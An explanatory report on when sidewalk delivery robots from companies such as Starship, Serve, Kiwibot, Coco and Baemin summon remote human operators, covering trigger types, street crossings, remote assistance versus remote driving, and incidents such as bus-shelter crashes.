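# When sidewalk delivery robots ask a remote human for help

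## How a sidewalk delivery robot gets help from a person

A sidewalk delivery robot is a small wheeled vehicle that carries food, groceries or parcels a short distance along the sidewalk from a shop to a customer. Companies such as Starship, Serve Robotics, Coco and Kiwibot run fleets of them, as does Baemin, a South Korean food delivery platform. The robots drive themselves most of the way and depend on a remote operator for the rest. This is a person who watches or helps over a mobile network, and companies variously use the terms supervisor, assistant or teleoperator. A trigger is any place, condition or event that brings the operator into a robot's decisions. No company appears to publish its full trigger rules, so public understanding of them relies on partial company accounts, a few outside observers and some inference.

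### One delivery

Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the American company's annual report to regulators for 2025, describes a typical day for its robots. In the morning they leave a depot near the area they serve. When a robot accepts an order, it drives to the restaurant, waits outside and alerts the staff, often through the tablet they already use for delivery apps. Someone comes out to load the food, and the robot sets off for the customer. A remote supervisor may help it cross intersections or get past any spot it cannot get through by itself. When it arrives, the customer walks to the curb, unlocks the cargo bin and takes the food. If the robot is damaged or its battery is too low for the trip home, a nearby worker goes out to repair it or bring it back (field retrieval).

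That is already four people for one dinner, counting the customer, and outside observers have found more. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026), two researchers walked alongside delivery robots in two Seoul districts that serve as state-supported test areas. They saw workers in casual clothes and face masks following the robots and adjusting their routes and speed with phones and controllers. The workers kept out of sight when a customer arrived and came forward only if the customer had trouble with the pickup. Shop staff could press an "SOS" button in an app to summon a second robot when an order did not fit into one. Test areas probably need more workers than a mature service does, but the study is a reason not to assume that all the help comes from a distant control room.

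### The machine

PBIC, an American information centre on walking and cycling, describes the common type of robot in *Sharing Spaces with Robots* as under four feet tall and under 100 pounds unloaded, moving on sidewalks at roughly 1 to 3.5 miles per hour. Some newer models, including Serve's, can go much faster, although Serve tells pedestrians that its robots move at walking speed.

Cameras do much of the sensing. Starship's robots also have radar and time-of-flight sensors, which measure distance by timing reflected light. Serve's have ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. A mobile data connection carries the video and the robot's status to the operator. Most of the robots also use a map. Starship maps the pavements before it opens in a new place, so that its robots stay on approved routes within a fixed area. The map is part of the operating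 domain, meaning the places, speeds and weather in which a company intends its robot to drive itself.

### The order of responses

Serve and Starship each describe part of what happens when something gets in a robot's way. Together, their descriptions suggest that the robot responds first and a person gets involved only late in the process.

The robot first tries to solve the problem by driving differently. Serve Robotics says on its *Accessibility* page that in a tight space its robots slow down, yield or look for another safe route. Starship's *Robots ‘in the wild’* (2022), a guide for pedestrians, describes much the same behaviour and adds that the robot reverses out of the way on a pavement too narrow for two.

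If that fails, the robot stops. Stopping causes little trouble for a machine that moves at walking pace. Serve also fits a mechanical brake that stops the robot if power or computing fails. Engineers who work on self-driving cars call the equivalent state a minimal risk condition. The risk is small for a sidewalk robot but not zero. A stopped robot can block a wheelchair user, and one that stops partway across a street is standing in traffic.

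Next, the robot reports its state. One of Starship's patents, summarised in Verdict's *Starship Technologies gets grant for autonomous interaction method*, describes a robot that sends an assistance request to a central server, which evaluates the request and can forward it to an operator's terminal. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a design study for road vehicles, describes how such a system might work at scale. In its design, software rates each request by urgency and other characteristics, puts it in a queue and matches it with the next suitable operator, who looks over the scene and chooses how to resolve it. It is not public whether any sidewalk company queues its requests this way.

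The operator then advises the robot or steers it. If neither works, because the robot is on its side or has a flat battery, the company sends a worker.

Real episodes can skip steps. An operator may be involved at a crossing before anything has gone wrong, and a robot can go straight from driving to field retrieval after a collision. Bystanders can also get involved at any point. Starship invites passers-by to press the button at a traffic light for a waiting robot, help one that has fallen off a curb or gotten stuck in a tight space, or tell customer service. Serve prints a customer service number on its robots in raised lettering and braille. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, a study of 117 TikTok videos and their comments, recommends that robots also signal their own limits so that people nearby understand that they need help.

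### Four kinds of trigger

Some triggers are places on the robot's map, such as street crossings. Serve Robotics lists intersections among the points where its supervisors can assist, and says more generally that they are available in "specific, predefined situations". With a place trigger, the software compares the robot's position with the map and brings in the operator when the robot reaches a listed point. This doesn't depend on an estimate of danger, so it happens even if the robot's cameras have missed every car on the road. But place triggers waste a good deal of the operator's attention, since the street may be empty, and they give no protection at places that aren't listed. A mapped crossing isn't necessarily a trigger. According to Starship's *What can we help you with?*, the company's robots cross only at points mapped beforehand, but the company does not say there that reaching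 one summons a person.

Other triggers are conditions, such as the robot finding no safe way forward because a delivery van has parked across the whole sidewalk. The robot's software must detect that none of its available plans is good enough, or that its sensor data can't be trusted, which is much harder to build than a list of crossings. Starship states its principle this way: "If in doubt, the robot will not cross." A patent application by three of its inventors, *Mobile Robot Having Collision Avoidance System for Crossing a Road* (Korjus, Heinla and Reinpõld, 2023), shows what doubt could mean in engineering terms. In that design, the robot may set off when it detects no moving objects, the light is green, and it is reasonably certain that the weather has not hidden a car from it. Starship's robots on the street may follow other rules. Kiwibot describes its trigger more loosely, saying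 that its robots need a supervisor when the conditions for safe autonomous driving "are not fully met".

The system therefore depends on how accurately the robot estimates its own uncertainty. A robot that overestimates it calls for help it doesn't need, which costs money, but underestimating it is worse. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News, for *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, that frequent calls from a self-driving car are not a safety problem in themselves; the danger is a car that should have called and is "driving confused without realizing it". Sidewalk robots can have the same problem. After a Serve robot crashed into a bus shelter, the company's chief executive, Ali Kashani, explained that three sensors had failed at once and that the glass was hard to see, as GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots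 still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports. A robot can easily recognize that it needs help when a parked van blocks its path, but glass that its sensors barely register looks like open sidewalk, so nothing prompts the software to call anyone.

An event such as an impact or a fall can also trigger a request for help. Serve lists monitoring for unexpected motion among its safeguards, which could reveal that a robot has tipped over or been hit. Detecting an event is easier than detecting that a plan may be wrong, because the event has already happened and shows up in the sensor data. However, the operator gets involved only after any harm has occurred.

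Finally, a person may notice a problem before the robot does, either an operator who sees something odd on a video feed or a pedestrian who calls the number on the lid. In late summer 2026, a woman out running in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco robots crowding the sidewalk. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) included Coco's explanation that an error had made several robots reroute at the same moment as they left their station. Each robot had a route and was following it, so the robots may not have detected a problem. A person sees such a crowd at once, but a robot's own checks may miss it. Coco did not say in its published explanation whether its operators had spotted the cluster before the runner did.

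### Assistance and driving

The operator's role varies widely, and the terms for it come from self-driving cars. In remote assistance, the operator gives permission, information or a suggested path, and the machine does the driving. In remote driving, the operator steers the machine directly, using its cameras. AVSC (2023), a best-practice guide from an industry group called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, defines remote assistance as guidance given without direct control of the vehicle.

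The group's director, Darcyne Foldenauer, gave AutoVision News an example. A car finds its lane blocked by construction equipment, with temporary lines leading onto the shoulder, where it normally isn't allowed to drive. It sends its sensor data to a human assistant, who confirms that it may follow the lines. The car then drives itself around the construction. Similarly, a sidewalk robot's operator could confirm that the robot may use the temporary walkway around a building site.

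The distinction between remote assistance and remote driving determines who is responsible for avoiding a crash. Koopman explained that a remote assistant has no duty to spot danger, and the vehicle remains responsible for its own safety throughout. A remote driver must watch for danger through a video link. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on what automated vehicles should do after they stop, identifies network delay and lost connections as the main concerns with direct remote control. Delay matters less for a slow robot than for a car, but a robot moving at three miles an hour still travels about two feet during a half-second delay.

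Sidewalk companies do not fall neatly on one side of this line. Sodexo's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for a campus where Kiwibot's robots deliver food, says that supervisors monitor the robots and are trained to take control of them after a warning. Serve's system is effectively a hybrid. Its robots override a supervisor's command and brake if the command would cause a collision, which implies that supervisors can tell a robot to move.

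Two further cases are hard to classify. In 2019, The Hustle's *Human-guided burrito bots raise questions about the future of robo-delivery* reported that workers in Colombia were using GPS and the cameras to send the Kiwi company's robots in Berkeley new instructions every few seconds. The workers were not steering directly, but the robots could not have gone far without them. The other case is a bus shelter crash involving a Coco robot, two days after Serve's. GRASP Lab reports that Coco's Carl Hansen attributed it partly to a remote operator's decision to take the robot around a post and through the shelter. That account fits an operator who steered the robot equally as well as one who marked a path for it to follow. For sidewalk robots, then, the distance a robot travels on its own between human inputs is more informative than either label.

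### Watching and being called

An operator can watch a robot all the time or do other work until a request arrives. The second arrangement lets one person look after many robots, which greatly affects the cost of a delivery. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that Baemin's operators used to watch every robot continuously and now receive a specific task only when a robot needs intervention.

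Other companies are harder to classify. Starship says a remote assistant "constantly" monitors its robots. Serve tells investors in its annual report that in certain environments its robots drive without a supervisor overseeing their movements, but it tells the public on its accessibility page that trained operators continuously monitor the robots. Both statements can be true if "monitor" means watching a screen that shows the state of the whole fleet, rather than having a person watch each robot's video feed.

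Britain's standards body, BSI (2023), distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance in its vocabulary for automated vehicles. A person who monitors the road from afar, ready to step in immediately for safety, counts as a remote driver even without touching the controls. A remote assistant provides information or advice in response to an event. The definitions cover road vehicles, but the same reasoning applies to sidewalk robots. A person who watches constantly is part of the safety system, whereas a robot with on-call help has to stay safe by itself and relies on the person only to get moving again.

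The choice also changes which triggers matter. An operator who watches constantly can notice a problem that the robot has missed. Operators who wait to be called mostly can't, so getting help depends on the robot's low confidence, its map or its detection of a collision triggering a call, with passers-by as the remaining check. Serve argues that this is still safer, because human supervisors make mistakes and a robot that relies mainly on them is exposed to those mistakes. The argument suits Serve, which sells its autonomy as cheaper than its competitors' remote operation, but it is reasonable provided the robot reliably detects when it is in trouble.

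### What the evidence can bear

There are four kinds of evidence about when this help arrives. Companies write the rules that trigger a request for help, but their public statements describe intentions and are worded for customers and investors. After a crash, the company may be the only source for the cause, as it was with both bus shelters. Operating figures are hard to compare because companies count interventions differently, and outsiders can seldom check them. *CostNav* (2025), a research benchmark for the economics of robot navigation, had to take its remote-assistance rate from Serve's own description of its operations. Field studies record what robots do without relying on the company's account, but they tend to be small, and a researcher on the pavement cannot see the operator's screen. The observations in the Mineta Transportation Institute's *Robots Among Us* (2022), from San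 José and a nearby mall, came to twelve hours. Incident reports and videos show failures that companies would not volunteer, but only those that somebody saw and thought worth posting.

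## What companies say about street crossings

Companies talk more openly about street crossings than about most other triggers, perhaps because it is obvious why a small robot might need help crossing a road. Starship's robots used to ask a person for help when they crossed, but the company now says that almost all crossings happen without human help. Serve Robotics still gives crossings as its first example of when remote supervisors assist. Kiwibot's engineers called the road the only place where their robots needed people, then described the remaining human role more vaguely.

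### Why crossings are hard

In an undated blog post, two Kiwibot engineers split sidewalk driving into four problems: staying centered on the sidewalk, identifying the crossing, identifying when it is safe to cross, and crossing. Three of the four concern crossing the road, which is only a small part of most routes.

Once it has found the crossing, the robot must line up with it. It usually leaves the sidewalk by a curb ramp, a short slope to the street, and at many American corners a single ramp points diagonally into the middle of the intersection. Driving straight down such a ramp would take the robot to the wrong place, so it has to know its position to well within the width of a crosswalk. Starship's chief executive, Ahti Heinla, told Koetsier in *Here’s the biggest robot delivery company you’ve never heard of* that GPS is not accurate enough for the company's purposes. Its robots compare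 camera images with a prebuilt map and navigate with an accuracy of about an inch. They can also climb curbs, so a missing ramp is less of a problem.

At crossings with a signal, the software must pick out the right lamp, sometimes in glare or from behind a truck. Even if it reads the signal correctly, a car may still cross the robot's path. In much of the United States, drivers may turn across a crosswalk while the walk signal is on, though they must yield to anyone there. A driver looking for people may not notice a knee-high robot, so Starship fits its robots with an illuminated orange flag.

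The software then has to estimate whether the robot can get across before the next vehicle arrives. Starship Technologies' *Robots and road users* (2022) gives the range at which the company's robots detect moving objects as up to 90 meters. A car at 30 miles per hour covers that distance in a little under seven seconds. A robot moving at about four miles per hour, the speed listed in the company's *Are Starship robots safe for pedestrians?*, needs about four seconds to cross a two-lane street seven meters wide, which leaves a margin of less than three seconds. A car at 50 miles per hour would arrive in about four seconds, leaving almost no margin. These rough estimates ignore the time the robot takes to start moving and assume that no parked van hides the car.

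A robot on a sidewalk can usually stop if its software can't determine a safe move. In the road, stopping leaves a low robot in a traffic lane, continuing may put it in front of a car, and reversing works only while the way back is clear. The software therefore has to make most of the decision before the robot leaves the curb. It also has to check that the opposite ramp is clear, since a car parked across it could strand the robot in the street.

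A remote operator can therefore help mainly at the curb. An operator alerted when the robot is halfway across has to open the video, look in several directions and choose an action, and by then the robot would normally have finished crossing a two-lane street. That is probably why Serve and, in its early years, Starship brought in operators for crossings instead of waiting for a robot to get into trouble.

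### Starship

Starship gave its earliest and plainest account of street crossings in early 2017. Its communications manager, Henry Harris-Burland, demonstrated two robots at the Washington Auto Show and told reporters that they were 99 percent autonomous. Green Car Reports (2017) added that in unfamiliar or complex situations, "including at the moment crossing roads", the robots asked for help from a person in a central facility, who could see through a robot's cameras and tell it what to do next. "At the moment" probably means "for now" rather than "at the moment of crossing". Starship had 75 to 80 robots at the time, all in tests.

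Starship's 99 percent autonomy figure is somewhat hard to reconcile with a human being involved in every road crossing. If an operator steered the robot across, a single seven-meter street every 500 meters would put more than one percent of the distance under human control. The two statements fit together more easily if the operator only told the robot when to go and the robot drove itself across. This is a guess, since Starship did not explain how it calculated the percentage, but it shows that a high autonomy figure is possible even with a person involved in every crossing.

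In March 2017, Michigan Public (2017) carried an NPR report on a Starship robot whose cameras could already recognize walk signals, traffic lights, crosswalks and stop signs. The company evidently did not consider recognizing a walk signal enough to let the robot act on it alone.

Starship published three posts about its robots within ten days in September 2022, and by then its description of crossings barely mentioned the operator. It wrote that the mapped crossing points may be zebra crossings (striped crossings where drivers must stop for pedestrians), traffic lights or unmarked places. If the sensors detect a vehicle nearby, the robot waits. Sometimes it sets off, detects a moving car and reverses to the curb, which the company calls normal behavior. This means that the software keeps checking after the robot has started and that the robot can back out of the first meter or two of a crossing.

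Starship Technologies' posts do not make clear whether the robot or a remote person decides when to cross. The company wrote that its robots cross only when it "is judged to be safe", and at traffic lights when the pedestrian light is green "or when it is deemed safe to do so", without saying who judges. Nine days earlier, in *Robots rolling around the community* (2022), it had described a remote assistant "confirming a robot's decisions and helping out if required". Both posts are consistent with a person approving each crossing.

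The line about traffic lights also seems to allow a robot to cross against a red pedestrian light. Starship Technologies' help page *How do Starship robots cross roads?* is stricter: the robots "adhere to traffic light signals" and take time to assess the traffic before crossing. The difference may come from the audience, since the 2022 posts address British readers, and pedestrians in Britain can legally cross on red.

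Starship's rule is that a robot in doubt does not cross, and this can apply even when a driver stops to let it go. According to Starship Technologies' *Do I need to stop at zebra crossings for a robot?*, drivers do not have to stop for a robot, and if they do, the robot will probably stay where it is because it detects the car. It waits until the road is clear. This is a sensible default, because a stopped car can start again at any moment and the software may have no reliable way to tell that the driver means to wait. On a busy road, though, the wait could be very long, and Starship does not say what ends it. The robot might plausibly alert an operator, who can understand a driver's wave, simply because it has waited past a time limit.

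Since 2025 Starship has mostly talked about crossings in numbers. In an April 2025 announcement carried by RoboticsTomorrow, *Starship Technologies Surpasses 8 Million Deliveries* (2025), the company said its robots crossed 125,000 "roads and driveways" a day. Late that year Heinla told Koetsier that the robots made about a million crossings a week and had made around 200 million in total. He said that with so many crossings "you're going to have some issues", and that it takes a decade to solve them. In *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026), published in April, Starship Technologies said its robots made more than 125,000 road crossings a day "without active human supervision". Chris Smith, its head of hardware engineering, said in a 2026 interview, Pulse 2.0's *Starship*, that 99 percent of crossings "happen without any human intervention".

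Smith's figure is the most useful one any company has given on the subject because it counts crossings rather than distance. It is unclear, though, whether it includes driveways. The 2025 count included them and the 2026 wording doesn't mention them, yet the daily total is the same even though the fleet grew from over 2,000 robots to over 3,000. Starship's totals of 200 million crossings and 22 million kilometers work out to one crossing every 110 meters, which is plausible for driveways and small side streets but very close together for larger roads. If driveways are still counted, many of the crossings made without human help were probably easy. The remaining one percent is about 1,250 crossings a day, and wide roads with turning traffic are likely to be over-represented among them.

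Starship Technologies has also changed how it describes supervision. When its fleet had covered six million miles, the company wrote that a remote assistant "constantly" monitors the robots. By 2026, after more than 14 million miles, it was describing crossings without "active" supervision. The change is probably real, since watching two crossings a second individually would take a very large staff. But "active" could still allow for people who look at a screen and act only occasionally.

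### The button at the traffic light

Some traffic lights show a walk signal only after somebody presses a button, which sidewalk robots can't do because they have no arms. In 2022, Starship dealt with this by asking passers-by to press the button.

Unusually, a remote operator can do little about this problem. The operator can see that the signal will not change but cannot press the button either. The operator can send the robot by another mapped route, let it cross in a gap in the traffic if the rules allow that, or wait for a pedestrian to press the button. Somebody will press it anyway to cross at a busy corner, but the robot may wait a long time at a quiet crossing or late at night.

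The better fix is to connect the robot to the signal. Starship wrote in the same post that its robots were already communicating with traffic light systems in some areas, so nobody had to press anything. It did not say how many areas, and the arrangement presumably depends on whoever runs the lights. Where it works, the software gets the state of the signal directly instead of reading the lamp through a camera. This removes a source of error and a delay, but it does not help with turning cars.

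### Serve Robotics

In its annual report for 2023, Serve Robotics said that remote operators "can assist robots when necessary, such as at intersection crossings" or when a robot cannot get through conditions such as a construction zone. The report for 2025, filed in March 2026, repeats the sentence almost word for word but calls the operators "supervisors". The words "can" and "when necessary" leave open whether a supervisor takes part in every crossing or only in difficult ones.

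A small change in wording elsewhere may matter more. In the older report, Serve Robotics said its robots could drive "on certain sidewalks" without a supervisor having to oversee their movement, which, taken literally, excluded the street. In the newer one it says "in certain environments", which could include a crossing. The change could also just reflect Serve's purchase in January 2026 of Diligent Robotics, whose robots work inside hospitals, since "sidewalks" would no longer describe the whole business. Serve does not say in the newer report that its robots now cross roads unsupervised, and it would have good reason to tell investors if they did.

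Serve explains in both reports, in almost identical words, why it keeps people involved. A machine that is safe with no human help takes much more time and money to build than a mostly automated one that can call on occasional human support, "especially when it comes to high consequence safety-critical decisions". Serve does not name crossings there, but they are the obvious example on a sidewalk robot's route. The robot is a heavy moving object among pedestrians, but Serve estimated in the 2023 report that a car carries over a thousand times more kinetic energy.

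Serve Robotics warned in both its 2023 and 2025 reports that supervisors make mistakes. In the 2023 report it added that the data networks used for supervision "frequently fail, slow down or get interrupted". The safety section of the 2025 report omits the point about networks, but the report's summary of risks still lists connectivity issues among the possible causes of safety incidents.

Serve can use people for the riskiest decisions and still distrust them if the person and the robot do different jobs. At a crossing, the supervisor could decide whether it is a good time to go while the robot's sensors check that moving will not cause a collision. Serve's list of safety features suggests something like this division.

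More recent figures do not show whether the division is shifting. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports Serve's December 2026 announcement that a new navigation model had cut supervisor interventions by a third overall, but does not separate crossings from other interventions.

### The brake that overrides the operator

Serve's robots have a feature, which the company calls automatic emergency braking, that can override a supervisor's mistaken command. For example, a supervisor may see an empty street on the video and tell the robot to go. The video arrives with a slight delay, and the command takes another moment to travel back over the mobile network, so a cyclist may have come around the corner in the meantime. The robot's own sensors detect the cyclist, its software determines that carrying out the command would risk a collision, and the robot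 stops instead. None of this needs the network, so it still works when the connection is slow or lost.

The company's wording has become more cautious. In 2023 it wrote that the robot "will" override the supervisor, and in its report for 2025 that the robot "is designed to" do so. One would expect such caution from lawyers at a listed company, and the change is probably weak evidence about the brake.

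The brake keeps the robot from driving into things, but in a crossing the greater danger is a car driving into the robot. The 2023 report listed vehicle collision avoidance as a separate item. Serve Robotics wrote that its robots and supervisors "are trained to ensure legal and safe crossing of intersections and driveways", but that drivers can still cause collisions. It said the robots therefore assess the risk from nearby vehicles and act to reduce it, for example by stopping before a collision.

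Stopping is the right response when the robot has not yet entered the car's lane, but a poor one when it is already there and the driver has not seen it. Starship describes its robots backing out in that situation, but Serve's reports give stopping as the only example. The brake can cancel a command to go, but nothing in Serve's list would make a robot leave a lane in which it has stopped for a false alarm, such as a pedestrian who passes too close. Unless the software recovers, somebody has to tell the robot to move. This may be one reason to keep a supervisor at hand for crossings, where robots have frozen before.

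Serve's 2025 report no longer lists vehicle collision avoidance as a separate item. It includes vehicles in a general entry on obstacles, along with pedestrians, furniture and medical equipment. It also omits the earlier sentence about training supervisors to cross legally and safely. Serve may have shortened the list to make room for hospitals, and the change doesn't show that it removed the function. But the newer report gives less information than the older one about how a Serve robot handles a road.

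### Kiwibot

Kiwibot, by contrast, started with a person involved everywhere. In 2019, when it was still called Kiwi Campus, workers in Colombia guided its Berkeley robots by sending instructions every five to ten seconds, according to The Hustle. Each instruction was in effect a waypoint that gave the robot a short stretch of path to follow. The company called this "parallel autonomy", and its technology page showed the robots using computer vision to cross streets.

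At its top speed of 1.5 miles per hour, a Kiwibot covered three to seven meters between instructions. The average 200-meter trip would have taken about five minutes and required 30 to 60 instructions. Crossing a seven-meter street would have taken about ten seconds, so a worker would normally have sent at least one instruction while the robot was on the road. Workers were involved so often that no special trigger was needed for crossings, and they handled a Kiwibot the same way at a street corner as in the middle of a block.

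In the undated post that sets out the four problems, Kiwibot said that its robots could now stay centered on the sidewalk without help, a stage it called "corner to corner". They needed people only to cross the road, "which is the scenario with the most risks". This is the clearest crossing trigger that any of the companies has described, since a person takes part every time a robot reaches a corner. The engineers added that they were working on robots that would cross without human involvement.

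In a follow-up post, also undated, Kiwibot said that its robots had moved from level 3 to level 4 on its sidewalk-robot version of the industry's scale of driving automation. At level 3, a supervisor is needed at all times and the robot requests help with unusual cases. At level 4, the robot drives itself as long as certain conditions hold, such as good connectivity, a GPS signal and a map that allows safe navigation. Kiwibot said supervision was now necessary only for "very specific high-risk moments". The first level 4 robots went to Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles.

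The post does not say that Kiwibots now cross roads alone. Its list of what the robots can do includes following the sidewalk, avoiding collisions and "identifying street crossings". These abilities cover the first two of the four problems in the earlier post, but the list does not include judging when it is safe to cross, or crossing. The earlier post called crossing the riskiest scenario, so the "high-risk moments" very likely include it.

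How Kiwibots cross streets in late 2026 is unclear. Both posts are undated and now sit under a banner that reads "Something new is coming" and points visitors to a different website, so they are weak evidence of current practice. They are still good evidence of the order in which the company handed tasks to the robot.

### Coco and Baemin

Coco's practice at street crossings is harder to establish. The company's account of its bus shelter crash shows that its operators choose the robot's path at least sometimes. They could presumably also choose when to cross a street, but the account concerned an obstacle on the sidewalk, not a crossing.

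According to the full headline of Rojas's article, remote staff steer Baemin's robots through every crosswalk in Seoul, but the text does not support this. It lists a crowded crosswalk as one of several situations in which robots in general hand control to a person, and adds, without a source, that interventions cluster at crosswalks and construction zones. The headline is also hard to reconcile with the 99.2 percent of distance that Baemin's robots reportedly travel without human intervention, for the same reason that Starship's 99 percent was hard to reconcile with an operator steering across every road in 2017.

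### What the operator does at the curb

An operator driving the robot remotely across a street needs a good picture and a fast connection for the whole crossing. In remote assistance, the operator approves the robot's own plan to go and needs them only for a second or two at the curb, after which the robot crosses on its own. An operator might also only watch the crossing, and may then not notice a problem in time.

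Starship has said that its robots are "constantly monitored" and that its assistants are "confirming" decisions, and its help page about privacy refers to times when the robots "are operated by a remote assistant". None of these phrases is specifically about crossings. They are also hard to reconcile with a trade press article in Electro Optics, *Giving machine vision to grocery deliver robots*, which explained the robots' level 4 autonomy as meaning that they "are not controlled remotely".

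According to the company's privacy page, an assistant operating a robot sees only a lower-resolution feed, which the company blurs further to hide people's identities. The assistant therefore probably sees a distant car less well than the robot's own sensors do. This would make the assistant a poor judge of whether there is time to cross, but better at interpreting a broken signal or a driver waving the robot on. The feed's quality suggests that assistants approve crossings and solve problems rather than routinely steer, though a company could use a poor feed for steering too.

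Serve's "assist" could mean any of the three. The emergency brake shows that a supervisor's command can put a robot at risk of collision, but a supervisor could do that by pressing a "go" button at the wrong moment as easily as by steering with a joystick. Kiwibot's phrase "human intervention to cross the road" is no more specific.

A company that counts an intervention only when a person takes control could report very few, even if people approved a large share of its robots' crossings. Smith's phrase "without any human intervention" should ordinarily rule out approvals too, but Starship has not defined it. In the same interview with Pulse 2.0, Smith recalled Heinla showing him a control panel, on which they picked out a robot and watched it cross a road. Presumably nobody would count their watching as an intervention.

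An observer on the street cannot tell either, because a robot that pauses for five seconds at the curb looks the same whether it is waiting for a gap in the traffic or for somebody to press a key. A log of each crossing would settle the question if it recorded whether a person was connected, what commands that person could give and which they sent. None of these companies is known to publish such logs, and the law may not require it. Serve Robotics described American state and city permit rules as covering matters such as weight, speed, operating conditions, lights and identifying labels. In Britain, Lisa Johnson of Starship told a House of Commons committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the company had been operating since 2018 and was still waiting for a legislative framework.

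## What companies say about blocked paths, tip-overs, impacts and interference

A company can decide in advance whether a person should take part in a street crossing, because the crossing is on the map before the robot sets off. A sofa on the sidewalk or a kick from a stranger can come anywhere along the route, and someone or something has to detect the trouble before a remote operator can help. Serve Robotics has published the fullest account of what happens after that. Starship has said a good deal in scattered places, and Coco has said less. None of the three has explained how its robots detect a fall, a jammed wheel or a lost connection.

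### Serve's two levels of trouble

In *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (2026), Streeter, the company's head of safety, describes an emergency response plan that treats events according to their severity and context.

In a less severe event, a robot might enter an "untraversable or safety-constrained state". The software flags the problem, a remote supervisor gives "corrective guidance", and no further action follows.

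Streeter gives an impact as an example of a more severe event. The system immediately escalates it, with context and reasoning, to a remote supervisor, who reviews it first and, if necessary, passes it to an incident response team. That team decides whether somebody must intervene, possibly by going out to retrieve the robot. Before the robot goes back to work, staff from several parts of the company look for the root cause, make any changes they think necessary and reconsider how much risk the company should accept.

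Streeter gives one example for each level and no thresholds, so it is unclear how hard a knock has to be to count as an impact, or how long a robot tries to solve a problem before it flags one. "Untraversable" probably differs from "safety-constrained" in that the software seems to find no way through at all. A "safety-constrained" path may be one the software can find but is not allowed to use, since Streeter says that fixed rules based on physics keep the robot within set safety limits.

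Suppose movers have put a sofa down across most of a sidewalk. If the remaining gap is narrower than the robot, the path is untraversable. If the robot would fit but a mover is standing in the gap, its rules about distance from people could stop it. In either case, the supervisor can see the scene and may understand something about it that the software does not. If the movers have their hands under the sofa, the supervisor tells the robot to wait. If they have gone back indoors, the supervisor points out a driveway that leads around the sofa.

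In one real impact, a Serve robot went through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026. Its obstacle sensors had missed the glass, but hitting it should still have produced a jolt. Under the process Streeter describes, that jolt would bring in a supervisor, who would see broken glass on a public sidewalk and pass the event to the incident team. Serve sent a support crew, which cleared up the glass, according to a company statement quoted by Popular Science. GRASP Lab reports that Kashani, the chief executive, later said Serve had changed the software so that robots slow down around bus shelters. These steps match Streeter's sequence well, but Streeter was writing three months after the crash and does not say that the process worked this way in March.

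### Blocked and narrowed sidewalks

A robot can detect a blocked path with the same software that it uses to drive. The planner looks for a strip of free ground wide enough for the robot and its safety margin, and if there isn't one, the path is blocked. Streeter's word "untraversable" is the closest any company comes to confirming that its robots work this way.

Serve has used people to help robots with blockages for years. In 2022, a Serve robot rolled under yellow police tape and through a crime scene in Los Angeles. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Serve Robotics all apologies as delivery robot rolls through crime scene* quoted a company statement that robots have human supervisors to keep them safe, "for instance when navigating a blockage". The article attributed the failure to reroute to human error. The incident is an awkward example for the company because supervisors are there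 to handle situations like police tape.

Starship Technologies says on its help page that if one of its robots stops "for any reason", a remote assistant receives a notification and can take control and navigate the robot using low-resolution cameras. This appears in an answer about blind pedestrians, where the concern is that a robot might block someone's way. It is also the company's clearest statement that assistants can steer.

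Taken literally, the rule would produce a great many notifications. Starship's robots stop whenever something is directly in front of them, and the company told pedestrians in 2022 that a robot standing still for a short time "isn't uncommon". If the robots paused at each of their 125,000 daily road crossings, those pauses alone would trigger well over one notification a second. The notification is probably only a change of color or status on the assistant's screen, or the system sends it only after a delay. In another 2022 post, Starship described a more selective process, in which a robot that needs help alerts "Mission Control", the company's name for its operations team.

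Sometimes a robot stops even though it has plenty of room, because its software cannot interpret what it sees. According to the 2017 report carried by Michigan Public, a Starship robot would call for help at, for example, an unfamiliar driveway or a parked car with flashing lights. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares, struggling to move from LA* that Serve's co-founder MJ Burk Chun described a robot in Los Angeles that froze in front of a pet baby goat. Its software could recognize pedestrians but had not learned to recognize goats. A person can identify a goat in about a second, so a remote operator is well suited to this problem, although Burk Chun's anecdote does not include how the encounter ended.

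Coco tries to route its robots around blockages before they reach them. In an interview with Asplund (*Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*), chief executive Zach Rash described a real-time map that records cars parked across sidewalks, construction, broken traffic lights, and how crowded each stretch is at different hours. The fleet updates the map as it drives, so one robot has to encounter each new obstruction before the others can avoid it. Rash did not say whether that first robot calls an operator.

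Serve also uses maps that mark construction zones and enclosed spaces, according to Streeter, but only where they are available.

### Rerouting, waiting or calling

A robot in front of an obstruction can look for another route, wait for the obstruction to move, or call a person. Serve Robotics says in *Our commitments to accessibility* that its robots reroute "whenever possible" on blocked or congested sidewalks. Starship's robots go around an obstacle or stop until the route is clear.

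A 400-meter detour takes nearly four minutes at four miles per hour, and Rash puts the window for delivering hot food at 15 or 20 minutes. Rerouting can also move the problem elsewhere, as when several Coco robots in Chicago rerouted at once and crowded the same stretch of sidewalk.

A robot that calls for help takes up the operator's time. Rash gave the example of an operator watching ten robots. If one stalls and the other orders each arrive five minutes late as a result, Rash said, "that's not usable", because customers will want refunds. A company that wants one person to look after many robots therefore has a reason to limit how readily its robots call for help.

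Waiting costs the company least because the robot uses little power, nobody has to look at a screen, and many obstructions move on their own. But the robot can block pedestrians while it waits. A robot two feet wide on a four-foot sidewalk leaves two feet, less than the three-foot minimum that American accessibility standards generally set. Someone in a wheelchair may have to go back to the last curb ramp because a robot is waiting for a delivery van to leave.

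Serve says its robots recognize wheelchairs and strollers and will yield or pull off the sidewalk rather than make anyone move. Pulling off requires space beside the sidewalk, which is least likely to exist on the narrow sidewalks where it matters most. Naomi Fitter, who studies human-robot interaction at Oregon State University, told Business Insider that people's generally positive attitudes could sour if robots start blocking curb cuts or getting in pedestrians' way.

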